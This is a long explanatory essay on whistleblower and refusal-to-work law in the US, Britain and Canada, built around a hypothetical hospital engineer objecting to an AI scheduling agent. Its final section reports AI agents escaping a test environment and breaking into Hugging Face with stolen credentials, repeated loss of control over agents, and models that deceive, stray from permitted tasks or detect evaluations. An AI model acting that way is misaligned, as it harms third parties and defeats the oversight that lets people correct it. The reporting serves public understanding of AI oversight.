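Two years later, a New Jersey pharmacist could point to a rule. Sidney Kalman ran the pharmacy inside a Grand Union grocery store in Paramus. According to *Kalman v. Grand Union Co* (1982), his supervisor told him in June 1978 that the pharmacy would close on 4 July while the rest of the store stayed open. Kalman objected that state regulations forbade this and that he could lose his licence. The supervisor replied that "no one would know", and later told him the state pharmacy board had given permission. Kalman phoned the board and learned that the pharmacy had to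 open whenever the store did. It opened on 4 July with another pharmacist on duty, and on 5 July the company dismissed Kalman without giving a reason. The trial judge ruled for Grand Union, but the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court found a clear mandate of public policy. The plan plainly broke the regulation, so there was no need to weigh expert opinions.

Diana Mariani, a certified public accountant at Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado, relied on an ethics rule to challenge her dismissal. The Supreme Court of Colorado's *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996) recounts her testimony to the jury. After she objected to a series of accounting practices, her supervisor ordered her to describe the benefits of merging with the Blue Cross companies in New Mexico and Nevada. She could find none, because both companies were insolvent. He told her she would lose her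 job if she could not quantify some benefits. Her supervisors then replaced parts of her drafts with claims she considered misleading. The company dismissed her in February 1991, citing a restructuring.

Rule 7.3 of Colorado's accountancy board barred accountants from knowingly misrepresenting facts and from subordinating their judgement to others. The court rejected Blue Cross's argument that ethics codes are too varied and vague for an employer to know what they forbid. But it required that a provision serve the public rather than the profession, be more than merely technical, and clearly direct the professional to act or not to act. A court must also weigh the public benefit against the employer's need to make business decisions. Rule 7.3 met these conditions, and the court sent the case back for a new trial without awarding Mariani any money.

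The court also held that an employee can refuse without saying "I refuse", by objecting to a practice and then not taking part in it. This helps people who raise concerns politely and then quietly leave the task undone.

The accountancy board makes its rules under a state statute and can discipline accountants who break them, whereas the codes that IEEE and ACM publish have no statutory authority. An engineer who relied on a private society's code would therefore have a weaker case than Mariani's, although the Colorado judges did not limit their holding to official rules. The Supreme Court of Colorado was still quoting the decision in 2019.

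California's courts are stricter and require a public policy with a basis in a constitution or statute. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), the state's Supreme Court extended that basis to safety regulations that an agency adopts under a statute. Richard Green had inspected aircraft parts at Ralee since 1968. He said that from 1990 he saw the company ship parts that had failed his team's inspections. He complained to supervisors and the company president, and photocopied inspection reports as proof. Ralee changed its practice for parts going to Northrop but not, he said, for those going to Boeing. In March 1991 it closed the night shift, citing a fall in orders, and dismissed him and others. It kept several night-shift inspectors, some with less experience.

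Federal regulations required manufacturers such as Boeing to have inspection systems that covered their suppliers' parts. The majority held that this was enough to support Green's claim, since no reasonable parts maker could read those regulations and think it could supply defective parts. Green didn't have to prove that Ralee had broken the law, only that he had "reasonably based suspicions". The court sent his case back to the trial court.

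Justice Marvin Baxter, dissenting, objected that the regulation governed Boeing, not Ralee. He wrote that employers would now have to know every regulation that applied to the companies they did business with. His concern about notice was reasonable in general, but it is hard to sympathize with Ralee if, as Green alleged, it knowingly shipped aircraft parts that had failed inspection.

### What the employee has to show

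Although the states differ, these cases share a working test with four parts.

1. **A specific written rule.** Kalman had a pharmacy regulation and Mariani had Rule 7.3. Pierce had only a sentence from an oath.
2. **A public interest.** In a 1988 California case, an employee told management about his supervisor's history of embezzlement and lost his job. His claim failed because the information mattered to the employer and not to the public.
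3. **A violation, not a professional disagreement.** A New Jersey X-ray technician could sue after refusing to perform catheterisations, because it would have been illegal for her to do them. A Colorado nurse who refused to cut her staff's overtime, fearing for patients, could not. She relied on a licensing statute that contained only general principles.
4. **Dismissal because of the objection.** In California the objection must be "a substantial motivating reason" for the dismissal, according to Justia's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2003), a model jury instruction that the state's judicial authorities have since revised.

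An employee doesn't always have to prove an actual violation. In Colorado, she must have reasonably believed that the act was illegal, and Green needed only reasonable suspicions. Neither state protects an employee who merely thinks a lawful decision is unwise, even if she has good reasons.

Proving the reason for a dismissal is often difficult. Blue Cross cited a restructuring, Ralee cited a fall in orders, and Grand Union gave no reason. Employees usually have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as Kalman's dismissal the day after the holiday or Ralee's decision to keep less experienced inspectors. An engineer who objects in writing at least has dated proof that her manager knew of the objection.

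### Statutes that protect refusal

Three large states have statutes that mention refusal expressly. They differ on whether a danger to the public is enough.

| Statute | What an employee may refuse to take part in | Does danger suffice without a breach of law? | Must she be right about the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Conscientious Employee Protection Act | What she reasonably believes is unlawful, fraudulent or criminal, or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety, welfare or the environment | Only if it conflicts with such a mandate | No |
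| New York, Labor Law 740 | What she reasonably believes is unlawful, or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" | Yes | No |
| California, Labor Code 1102.5(c) | What would result in a breach of a statute, rule or regulation | No | Yes |

New Jersey's act, in FindLaw's text as of January 2024, covers anyone who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" such an activity. Rutgers University gives its employees the same wording. The act's phrase "clear mandate of public policy" comes from the test that Pierce failed, so courts may well look for a similarly definite source. The New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 1997, CHAPTER 98* (1997) amended the act so that licensed or certified health professionals may also refuse what they reasonably believe is improper patient care, but the act has no equivalent for engineers.

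The act also protects people whose job is to raise safety problems. Joel Lippman, the chief medical officer of the device maker Ethicon, regularly argued that the company should withhold or recall particular products. Weeks after he pressed for one recall, and soon after Ethicon carried it out, the company dismissed him, citing a relationship with an employee. A trial judge threw out his claim because warning about products was part of his job. In *Joel S. Lippman, M.D. v. Ethicon, Inc. and Johnson & Johnson, Inc* (2015), the Supreme Court of New Jersey unanimously rejected that reasoning and held that such employees need not exhaust every internal channel before they can claim protection. An employer therefore cannot defeat a claim under the act by arguing that an engineer in AI safety or quality assurance was only doing their job when they raised a problem.

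New York's Labor Law Section 740 used to be much weaker. Under the earlier wording, reproduced in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, the employer's conduct had to break a law and the violation itself had to create the danger. The current version took effect on 26 January 2022, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. It requires only a reasonable belief that there is a breach of law or a danger (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). An employee who reports to a public body must usually first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, but the statute does not require this of an employee who refuses.

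An employee in New York has two years to sue and can have a jury trial. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. It can also order the employee to pay the employer's legal fees if the case had no basis in law or fact.

California's refusal clause is the strictest. Under Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), the refused activity must be one that "would result in" a violation, and the clause does not mention the employee's belief. Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026) lists no amendment after the one that took effect in January 2024. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), the California Court of Appeal reversed a jury's award of almost $300,000 to a county employee for retaliation. Oncidi's *Employee Failed To Present Sufficient Evidence At Trial To Support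 Retaliation Claim* explains that the employee had to show that the activity would actually have broken a law, and that the judge had to decide that question.

The same section protects reporting more generously. An employee who tells a supervisor or an agency about a suspected violation needs only reasonable cause to believe there is one. CDF Labor Law (2025) describes the case of an employee named Contreras, who had misunderstood the Equal Pay Act. The trial judge set aside the jury's verdict in his favour for that reason, but the appeals court reversed, holding that an employee can be mistaken about the law, the facts or both and still be protected. When Green sued, this provision covered only reports to public agencies, but it now also covers reports inside the company.

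### The hospital engineer without a rule

Suppose the hospital engineer refuses to let the scheduling agent run unsupervised. No law forbids the plan, and the hospital dismisses her.

She would probably lose under the public policy exception in all three states whose courts decided these cases. In California she has no statute or regulation to cite. In New Jersey and Colorado she could cite the joint software engineering code, which serves the public and is more definite than an oath never to do harm. But the code doesn't specify how much evidence makes a belief in a system's safety "well-founded", and the hospital would call her refusal a difference of opinion. She does have an advantage over Pierce, because the hospital can't argue that her work was harmless when no regulator will examine the agent before it reaches patients.

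The statutes give her different answers:

- In New York she has a reasonable claim. She doesn't need a broken law, but her belief has to be reasonable and the danger substantial and specific. "Agents make mistakes" is too vague. If a trial run showed that more wrong cancellations go uncaught than with clerks, she could say who was in danger and how. The hospital might still reply that a few in every 10,000 aren't a substantial danger.
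- In New Jersey she would have to find a public policy that the plan conflicts with. A licensed nurse who refused to work with the same agent could rely on the patient-care ground and might win where the engineer lost.
- In California she has no protection for refusing. If she first reports the plan in writing and names a law she reasonably thinks it breaks, the reporting clause may protect her even if she is wrong. The hospital could then say that it dismissed her for the refusal and not for the report, and a jury might have to decide which.

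### The hospital engineer with a rule

If the state's health department had a regulation allowing a hospital to cancel a chemotherapy appointment only after a clinician approves, the order to run the agent without approval would violate it. The engineer could then rely on a specific rule that protects patients. She would not need to predict how often the agent will fail, because the plan itself would violate the rule. If she can prove that the hospital dismissed her for refusing, she should have a claim under the public policy exception in all three states and under all three refusal statutes.

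The regulation would protect only a refusal that matched it. If the manager added a clinician's approval for chemotherapy but let the agent cancel kidney dialysis on its own, her objection would be just as serious medically, but in California she could not rely on the regulation. She also could not rely there on a hospital policy that required human approval, because California's courts have said that the exception does not exist to enforce an employer's internal policies.

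### What missing standards cost her

Technical standards would let an engineer show a violation where she can now show only a risk. Green did not have to estimate the chance of a crash, because whether an aircraft part fails inspection does not depend on the inspector's opinion of the company. A court can check a disputed figure against accepted accounting principles. No binding standard covers error rates, trial runs or human approval, so the hospital engineer has to defend her own choice on each, and the manager can propose a different one.

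This weakens her case at several points in the legal test. A general duty of care is not specific enough for New Jersey, and in Colorado the provision must be "sufficiently concrete" for both sides to know what it requires. The judges' concern for fair notice also favours the hospital, which can say that it could not have known where the line was. Even in New York, where she needs no rule, a jury will find her belief easier to accept if she can point to a figure that someone else chose.

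The guideline on live systems from Choudhuri and colleagues' survey could help her there, as some evidence that her fear is reasonable. It is not public policy, because no legislature, agency or licensing board has adopted it.

A standard could also weaken her position. If a regulator allowed five uncaught errors in every 10,000 cancellations and the agent made three, the hospital could show that it had complied, and her objection would look more like Pierce's. A badly chosen limit might therefore protect fewer refusals than New York's danger test does without a standard.

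## Refusing for one's own safety or for one's religion

The hospital engineer would have clearer legal rights if the scheduling agent endangered her instead of the patients, or if her religion forbade her to use it. American law has protected both kinds of refusal for decades. A worker who fears for her life must show that the fear is reasonable, and a religious objector must show that her belief is sincere. Neither has to prove a risk to the public, but neither right helps an engineer worried only about a chemotherapy patient. Britain and several Canadian provinces come closer to protecting such an engineer.

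### The two maintenance men at Whirlpool

The American right to refuse dangerous work rests on a regulation that the Secretary of Labor issued under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980).

At Whirlpool's household appliance plant in Marion, Ohio, conveyors carried parts overhead, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught whatever fell off. Maintenance workers cleared the screen and sometimes had to step on it. Several had fallen partly through, and one had fallen to the floor and survived. In 1973 the company began fitting stronger mesh, but on 28 June 1974 a man fell to his death through a section it had not yet replaced. Whirlpool then forbade employees to step on the screen or its frame.

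On 7 July two maintenance men, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, told the superintendent that the screen was still unsafe. Two days later they asked the plant's safety director how to reach OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency. He told them, but added that they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. Deemer phoned OSHA that day. The following night their foreman ordered them to work on a section of the old screen, apparently in breach of the company's own ban. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

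An employer may not punish a refusal that meets five conditions. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memo she wrote as head of OSHA's whistleblower programmes, lists them:

1. The worker reasonably fears death or serious injury. A man had died on the same screen twelve days before Deemer and Cornwell refused.
2. She refuses in good faith. The trial judge found that the two men's fear was genuine.
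3. She has no reasonable alternative, such as a different task or a safer way of doing the same one. Whirlpool had devised a safer method, with hooks and mobile platforms, but the foreman ordered the men to do their usual work on the screen.
4. There is too little time to get the authorities to remove the danger. Deemer had called OSHA only the day before. A worker doesn't always have to call first, and Garrahan gives the example of a pipefitter who stopped welding when the lights went out.
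5. Where possible, she has asked the employer to correct the danger and failed. The men had gone to two managers.

A worker who misjudges whether she may refuse can lose her job, because a court may later find that she acted unreasonably. OSHA closed 165 complaints in the 2014 fiscal year, and 138 in the next, because the refusal did not qualify for protection. Garrahan thought investigators were sometimes too quick to close such complaints. A worker whose refusal does not qualify may still be protected for complaints she made beforehand, so she has good reason to put her objections in writing before she refuses.

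The first condition excludes the hospital engineer. The regulation covers an employee who must either refuse a task or risk "subjecting himself to serious injury or death", and giving an AI agent a log-in poses no danger to her. Garrahan gives a similar example of a worker who refused to operate a large machine with many blind spots unless somebody helped him avoid hitting pedestrians and colleagues. OSHA dismissed his complaint because he had no reasonable fear of death or serious injury. Garrahan criticised that investigation only for failing to establish whether the employer had punished him.

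### Jobs in which the public's safety counts

Congress has given broader rights to some transport workers, which OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* summarises. A seaman may refuse a duty that he reasonably fears will seriously injure him, other seamen or the public. A truck driver may refuse to drive a vehicle whose condition makes him reasonably fear serious injury to himself or the public. Both must first ask the employer to fix the problem.

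Railway and public transit workers have a right that is closer to an engineer's refusal to approve a release. They may refuse to authorise the use of safety-related equipment, track or structures that present an imminent danger of death or serious injury. An engineer at BART today could probably refuse to approve faulty train-control equipment under that rule, if the danger were urgent enough. No equivalent rule covers hospital software, although a missed cancer treatment can also kill someone.

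These laws suggest that a right to refuse for the public's sake can work. Truck drivers have one, and employers still move freight. Drivers have an easier judgment to make than the hospital engineer, though, because a mechanic can inspect the brakes and settle the dispute within the hour.

### Refusing together

Employees can also refuse as a group. The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not the workers have a union. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962). On 5 January 1959 the furnace heating a Baltimore machine shop was broken, and the temperature outside fell to 11 degrees Fahrenheit. Seven of the eight machinists on the shift went home, and the company fired them for leaving without permission. The court held that the firing was illegal, whether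 or not walking out was wise, and that the men did not have to make a specific demand first.

That makes group action easier to defend than a lone refusal under the OSHA regulation. Under a separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Saving provisions* (2022), employees who stop work in good faith over "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace are not on strike. This matters to unionised workers whose contracts forbid strikes.

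But the protection is for employees' interests as employees. During a heatwave in July 2002, a nursing home near Buffalo, New York, sent four residents to hospital within days, at least two of them with symptoms of dehydration. Carol Gunnersen, the nurse in charge, dialled the state's patient-care hotline and passed the phone to Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant. Pretending to be a resident's relative, Reed reported dehydrated residents and a lack of water for staff. The home fired Reed and suspended Gunnersen. A state inspector found no violations.

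In the National Labor Relations Board's *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc. d/b/a Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), three of the five members commended the two women for calling on the residents' behalf, but held that federal labor law did not protect them, because the call was not for themselves. One member compared patients' well-being to a factory's product, which workers may care about but which isn't a working condition. The two dissenters thought patient care and working conditions could not be separated in a nursing home. The majority said the law might have protected a complaint about the women's own thirst if it was stopping them from caring for patients.

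So engineers who jointly refuse to give the scheduling agent access, only out of concern for patients, would probably be unprotected on the same reasoning. They would have a stronger claim if they also objected, truthfully, to being on call every night to repair its mistakes. It is odd that the nurses would have been better protected had they acted more in their own interest. The Board's membership changes with each administration and it often reverses itself, so the 2004 decision is less secure than a Supreme Court ruling.

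### Britain and Canada

British law protects some refusals made for the public's sake. Section 100 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, *Health and safety cases*, makes it unfair to dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps "to protect himself or other persons" from a danger the employee reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. The protection applies from the first day of employment.

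About a month into his job, a chef named Masiak refused to cook partially defrosted chicken that he considered a hazard to public health, and left the premises. His employer argued that "other persons" meant only other employees. According to the law firm Thompsons' *Harvest Press Limited v McCaffrey*, which discusses both cases, the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled in 1999 that the phrase also covered members of the public, and sent his claim back for a new hearing.

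Another chef, Khaled Oudahar, refused to mop behind the fryers at a London health club because, he said, maintenance work had left wires hanging out of the wall. His manager investigated, believed a colleague who said the area was safe, and dismissed him. In *Oudahar v Esporta Group Ltd* (2011), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the dismissal was unfair if Oudahar reasonably believed there was a serious and imminent danger, took appropriate steps, and lost his job for taking them. The employer's disagreement was irrelevant, whereas Dr Pierce lost in New Jersey because the court saw the dispute as only a difference of opinion.

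A British hospital engineer would therefore have a real argument. Her main difficulty would be the word "imminent". Masiak's chicken might have reached a customer within the hour, whereas the agent might run for weeks before it cancelled the wrong appointment. She could also lose if she acted so negligently that a reasonable employer might have dismissed her, which makes switching off a running system riskier than declining to start it. If the danger isn't imminent, section 100 may still protect her for raising it, mainly where the workplace has no safety representative she could reasonably have gone through. The *Employment Rights Act 1996 (Protection from Detriment in Health and Safety Cases)* (2021) order extended protection from penalties short of dismissal to British workers who are not strictly employees.

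In Canada the answer depends on the province, because provincial law governs most workplaces, including most hospitals. The Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985) covers federally regulated industries such as banks and airlines. HR Insider's *Grounds for Refusing Dangerous Work* compares the grounds:

| Jurisdiction | Whose danger justifies a refusal |
|---|---|
| Federal code | The employee or another employee |
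| Ontario, New Brunswick, Prince Edward Island | The worker or another worker |
| Newfoundland | The worker or another person at the workplace |
| Manitoba, Nova Scotia, Quebec | The worker or another person |
| British Columbia | Any person |

The Government of Manitoba's *Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* and the Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* confirm the difference between those two provinces. An engineer in Winnipeg could cite the danger to patients as grounds for refusing, but an engineer in Toronto could not. In Newfoundland, an engineer might have to argue that a patient at home, unaware that the agent has cancelled his appointment, is "at the workplace".

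British Columbia has the broadest rule. Its regulation forbids anyone to carry out a work process, "or cause to be carried out", if they have reasonable cause to believe it would create an undue hazard to anyone's health and safety. That wording covers the manager who orders the deployment as well as the engineer. But lawmakers wrote these rules with machinery and building sites in mind, and an inspector might not accept that granting software permissions is a hazardous work process.

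The federal code's procedure for refusals is useful, even though the code does not cover patients. When an employee refuses a task, the employer must investigate immediately with the employee present. If they still disagree, members of the workplace safety committee investigate, and then, usually, the federal labour authorities do. While the authorities investigate, the employer may give the task to somebody else only if that person is qualified, will not be in danger, and knows about the refusal and the reasons for it.

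### Exemptions for religious belief

Religious objectors in the United States rely on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which requires an employer to accommodate an employee whose sincere religious belief conflicts with a job requirement, unless doing so would cause the employer undue hardship. For decades, many courts accepted almost any cost that was more than trivial as undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), which concerned a postal worker who would not deliver parcels on Sundays, the Supreme Court held that the burden must be substantial in the context of the employer's business.

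Erin Maus, the North Carolina software engineer, works for a large technology and entertainment company. Gizmodo's *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions* reports that she asked for an exemption in April 2026 and got it in May. She now writes and reviews her code by hand. David Durman, the University of Kentucky administrator, was not under a mandate. *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he applied because he feared one was coming. The university approved his request on 25 September after finding that the exemption would not unduly burden his department. Durman accepts autocorrect but objects to generative AI because it can involve "the offloading of cognitive ability" and of decisions.

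The hospital engineer might object in much the same way to letting an agent decide which patient loses a slot. Durman got an exemption because his belief was part of his humanism, and American law treats some ethical systems without a god as religions.

Lawyers expect more requests for religious exemptions from using AI at work. *Employees religious objection to using AI for work* (2026), from the AI law site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, concludes that employers will probably have to grant them unless they can prove "substantial increased costs". Law professors and employment lawyers similarly advised companies to consider such requests seriously in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026).

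Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, a formal letter on church teaching, may give Catholics something to cite, but Maus received her exemption before it was published. A claimant doesn't need her church's backing either. Corporate Compliance Insights cites *Ringhofer v. Mayo Clinic Ambulance*, in which a federal appeals court let a Christian employee pursue a claim against a vaccination requirement even though many other Christians had taken the vaccine. By the same reasoning, a Catholic could object to an AI tool that a local priest uses. Canadian human-rights law also requires employers to accommodate religion up to the point of undue hardship.

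Claimants may find it harder to win under the *Groff* test as AI improves. An employer with productivity gains like those He and colleagues measured could argue that one engineer writing code by hand is a substantial cost, an argument that would have been difficult to make in 2023.

### The same engineer with two different reasons

Suppose the hospital engineer shares Maus's beliefs. She asks to be excused from the agent project on religious grounds, and the hospital gives her other work because a colleague can set up the agent. She keeps her job, but the agent still goes live on Friday and cancels the same appointments it would have cancelled if she had set it up.

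Suppose instead that she has no religious objection but has run a trial and found that the agent's errors go uncaught. She asks for the same reassignment. In most states the hospital may refuse and dismiss her, unless she can show that the dismissal violates a clear public policy or falls under a statute like New York's.

Claiming a religious exemption might even be the worse choice for patients, because her evidence helps them only if it reaches somebody who will act on it. An exemption would take her off the project and leave the trial results with someone who had no part in producing them. Under *Groff*, an exemption is also easiest to get when it matters least to the deployment. The hospital can excuse her with almost no hardship if any of ten colleagues can grant the agent access, but it has a much better claim of hardship if only she can.

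### Can the difference be defended?

The two rights serve different purposes. Title VII exists so that people of every faith can hold a job, and judges are badly placed to decide whether a religious belief is true. The safety of a scheduling agent is a question of fact. The hospital employs the engineer partly for her opinion on it, but it also has the opinions of her manager, the patient-safety officer and the clinicians. If every professional could decline work she judged unsound, employers would face refusals over the technical disagreements that engineers have every week.

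Congress has been wary of giving individuals this sort of power. When it wrote the 1970 safety act, it rejected a proposal to let Labor Department officials temporarily close a dangerous plant without a court order. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal regulation partly because it was much weaker than that proposal. Under the regulation, Deemer and Cornwell could refuse to go onto the screen themselves, but they couldn't order anyone else off it.

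That is a good argument against letting one engineer veto a deployment, but Maus, like Pierce, asked only to step aside. Reassigning an engineer burdens the hospital equally whether she objects because of her faith or her test results.

The strongest argument for protecting the engineer is that she may be the only person who both understands the risk and has a reason to object. Deemer and Cornwell could see the mesh, so a right to protect themselves was useful to them. A chemotherapy patient doesn't know that an agent controls his appointment, so he can't refuse on his own behalf. It is hard to justify giving the engineer less protection than a truck driver, who may refuse to drive to protect strangers on the road.

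Her judgment is harder to check than the driver's, but the law already has ways to handle that. A right modelled on the truck drivers' could require her to reasonably believe there is a danger of serious injury and to have first asked the employer to fix the problem, while leaving the employer free to reassign her. A hardship limit like the one in *Groff* would cover cases where half the department refuses. Such a right would be worth having, and the objection about constant technical disputes is much weaker if the right applies only when there is a danger of serious injury.

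It would not stop the agent. The most promising addition is the Canadian rule about replacements. If the hospital had to tell the next engineer in writing why the first one refused, he would have the trial results from the start. He might refuse too, or grant the log-in only if a clerk approves each cancellation.

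## The OpenAI dismissals of 2026 and the whistleblower laws for AI

An engineer taken off an unsafe project can still tell others what she knows, but whether she keeps her job may depend on whom she tells. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Two of them had been dealing with outside AI safety experts. California already had a whistleblower law for companies like OpenAI, but it protects reports to officials and managers, not to outside experts.

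### The Hugging Face attack and the dismissals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

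OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, six days of access, and that critics thought METR got too little time and access. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

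The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". A week later, after they had published a letter of protest, it said that a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but that it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

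Press reports include some details that OpenAI left out. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to him, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, sharing it would be more serious than discussing safety research in general.

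### What the three researchers say

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny sharing anything outside the mandates of their jobs, and each describes a different set of events.

Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along.

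Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, so that people can check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. He says he coordinated with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

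Wang's account concerns her access to an executive's email, not outside evaluators. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT did not. The executive's messages arrived mixed with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

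OpenAI's account and Korbak's can both be true. A company may want an employee to talk to an evaluator and still object to the channel he used or to something he disclosed. Only the messages would settle that, and some may no longer exist because disappearing messages were used. The letter is much more specific than anything OpenAI has published, which makes it somewhat more credible, but its writers have an obvious interest in having their version believed. OpenAI may also have ordinary reasons for saying little, since employers who publish an employee's alleged misconduct risk a defamation suit.

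Wang's dismissal is the hardest to defend on the facts now public. If she reported the mistake at once, a warning and a working IT ticket would have dealt with it. OpenAI says it found several violations across the three cases, so it may know of something she has not mentioned.

OpenAI had dismissed another researcher after a similar dispute in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner said he lost his job after sharing a memo with outside researchers, and thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses his account. He too said he had first checked the document for sensitive material. Two such disputes in three years suggest that OpenAI's staff and managers disagree about who decides what is safe to share.

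The three also argue that their dismissals frighten the people who remain. If "conduct that was considered normal last month" is now grounds for dismissal, they wrote, nobody at OpenAI knows what is allowed. Outsiders can't measure that fear. But open disagreement had been common at OpenAI, where 394 employees had signed a petition for slower development, and a vague explanation for a sudden dismissal probably does make people more careful about whom they talk to. OpenAI could reduce the effect without discussing the three by publishing rules on contact with outside evaluators, as Korbak and colleagues asked.

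### Inquiries since October

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the dismissals outrageous. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. As members of the minority party, they could not compel an answer.

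The lawmakers also wrote, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had left those warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

In the week of the dismissals, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and news broke of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). He alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI obstructed his inquiry by handing over mostly public material and redacted messages. According to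 Bonta, the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta's claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither would get a researcher's job back. The three researchers do not appear to have sued.

### A model that failed its own company's tests

A few days before the dismissals became public, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) described how OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra without anyone having to refuse anything. The model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, confirmed this. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had been more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the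 tasks it had permission to do.

With a release gate like this, the company first sets a standard, then tests the model against it, and holds the model back if it fails. An engineer who thinks the model is unsafe can rely on the test result instead of defying a manager. The hospital could do the same with its scheduling agent by deciding before the trial that the agent will not go live if it leaves more wrong cancellations uncaught than the clerks do. Then nobody would have to risk their career by saying no.

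OpenAI's record shows several limits of gates. The company writes the standard and can lower it. The gate also controls only release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models during testing. Stopping them would have required a second gate, before a model could act on systems connected to the internet. According to the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI has since paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The lawmakers want the pause to last until independent oversight exists.

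A test can also be a poor guide to real use, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, showed more signs of detecting evaluations, according to the company's system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

A gate depends most on the people who run the tests and report bad results. Balesni worked on alignment evaluations, and Korbak had helped find out why Astra-class models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. There is no sign that the shelving and the dismissals are connected. But an evaluator who fears for her job may design an easier test or describe a failure more mildly, and the gate would then open without anyone breaking a rule.

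### Who may report what, to whom, and with what remedy

Whether a whistleblower law protects someone depends on whom it covers, what she may report, to whom she may report it, and what remedies she has if her employer punishes her. The laws that apply to AI differ widely on these points.

| Law | Who is covered | What she may report | To whom | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees |
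| New York, Labor Law 740 | Employees of any employer, and some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, penalties |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees of any employer | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Government agencies, courts, supervisors, directors | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages |
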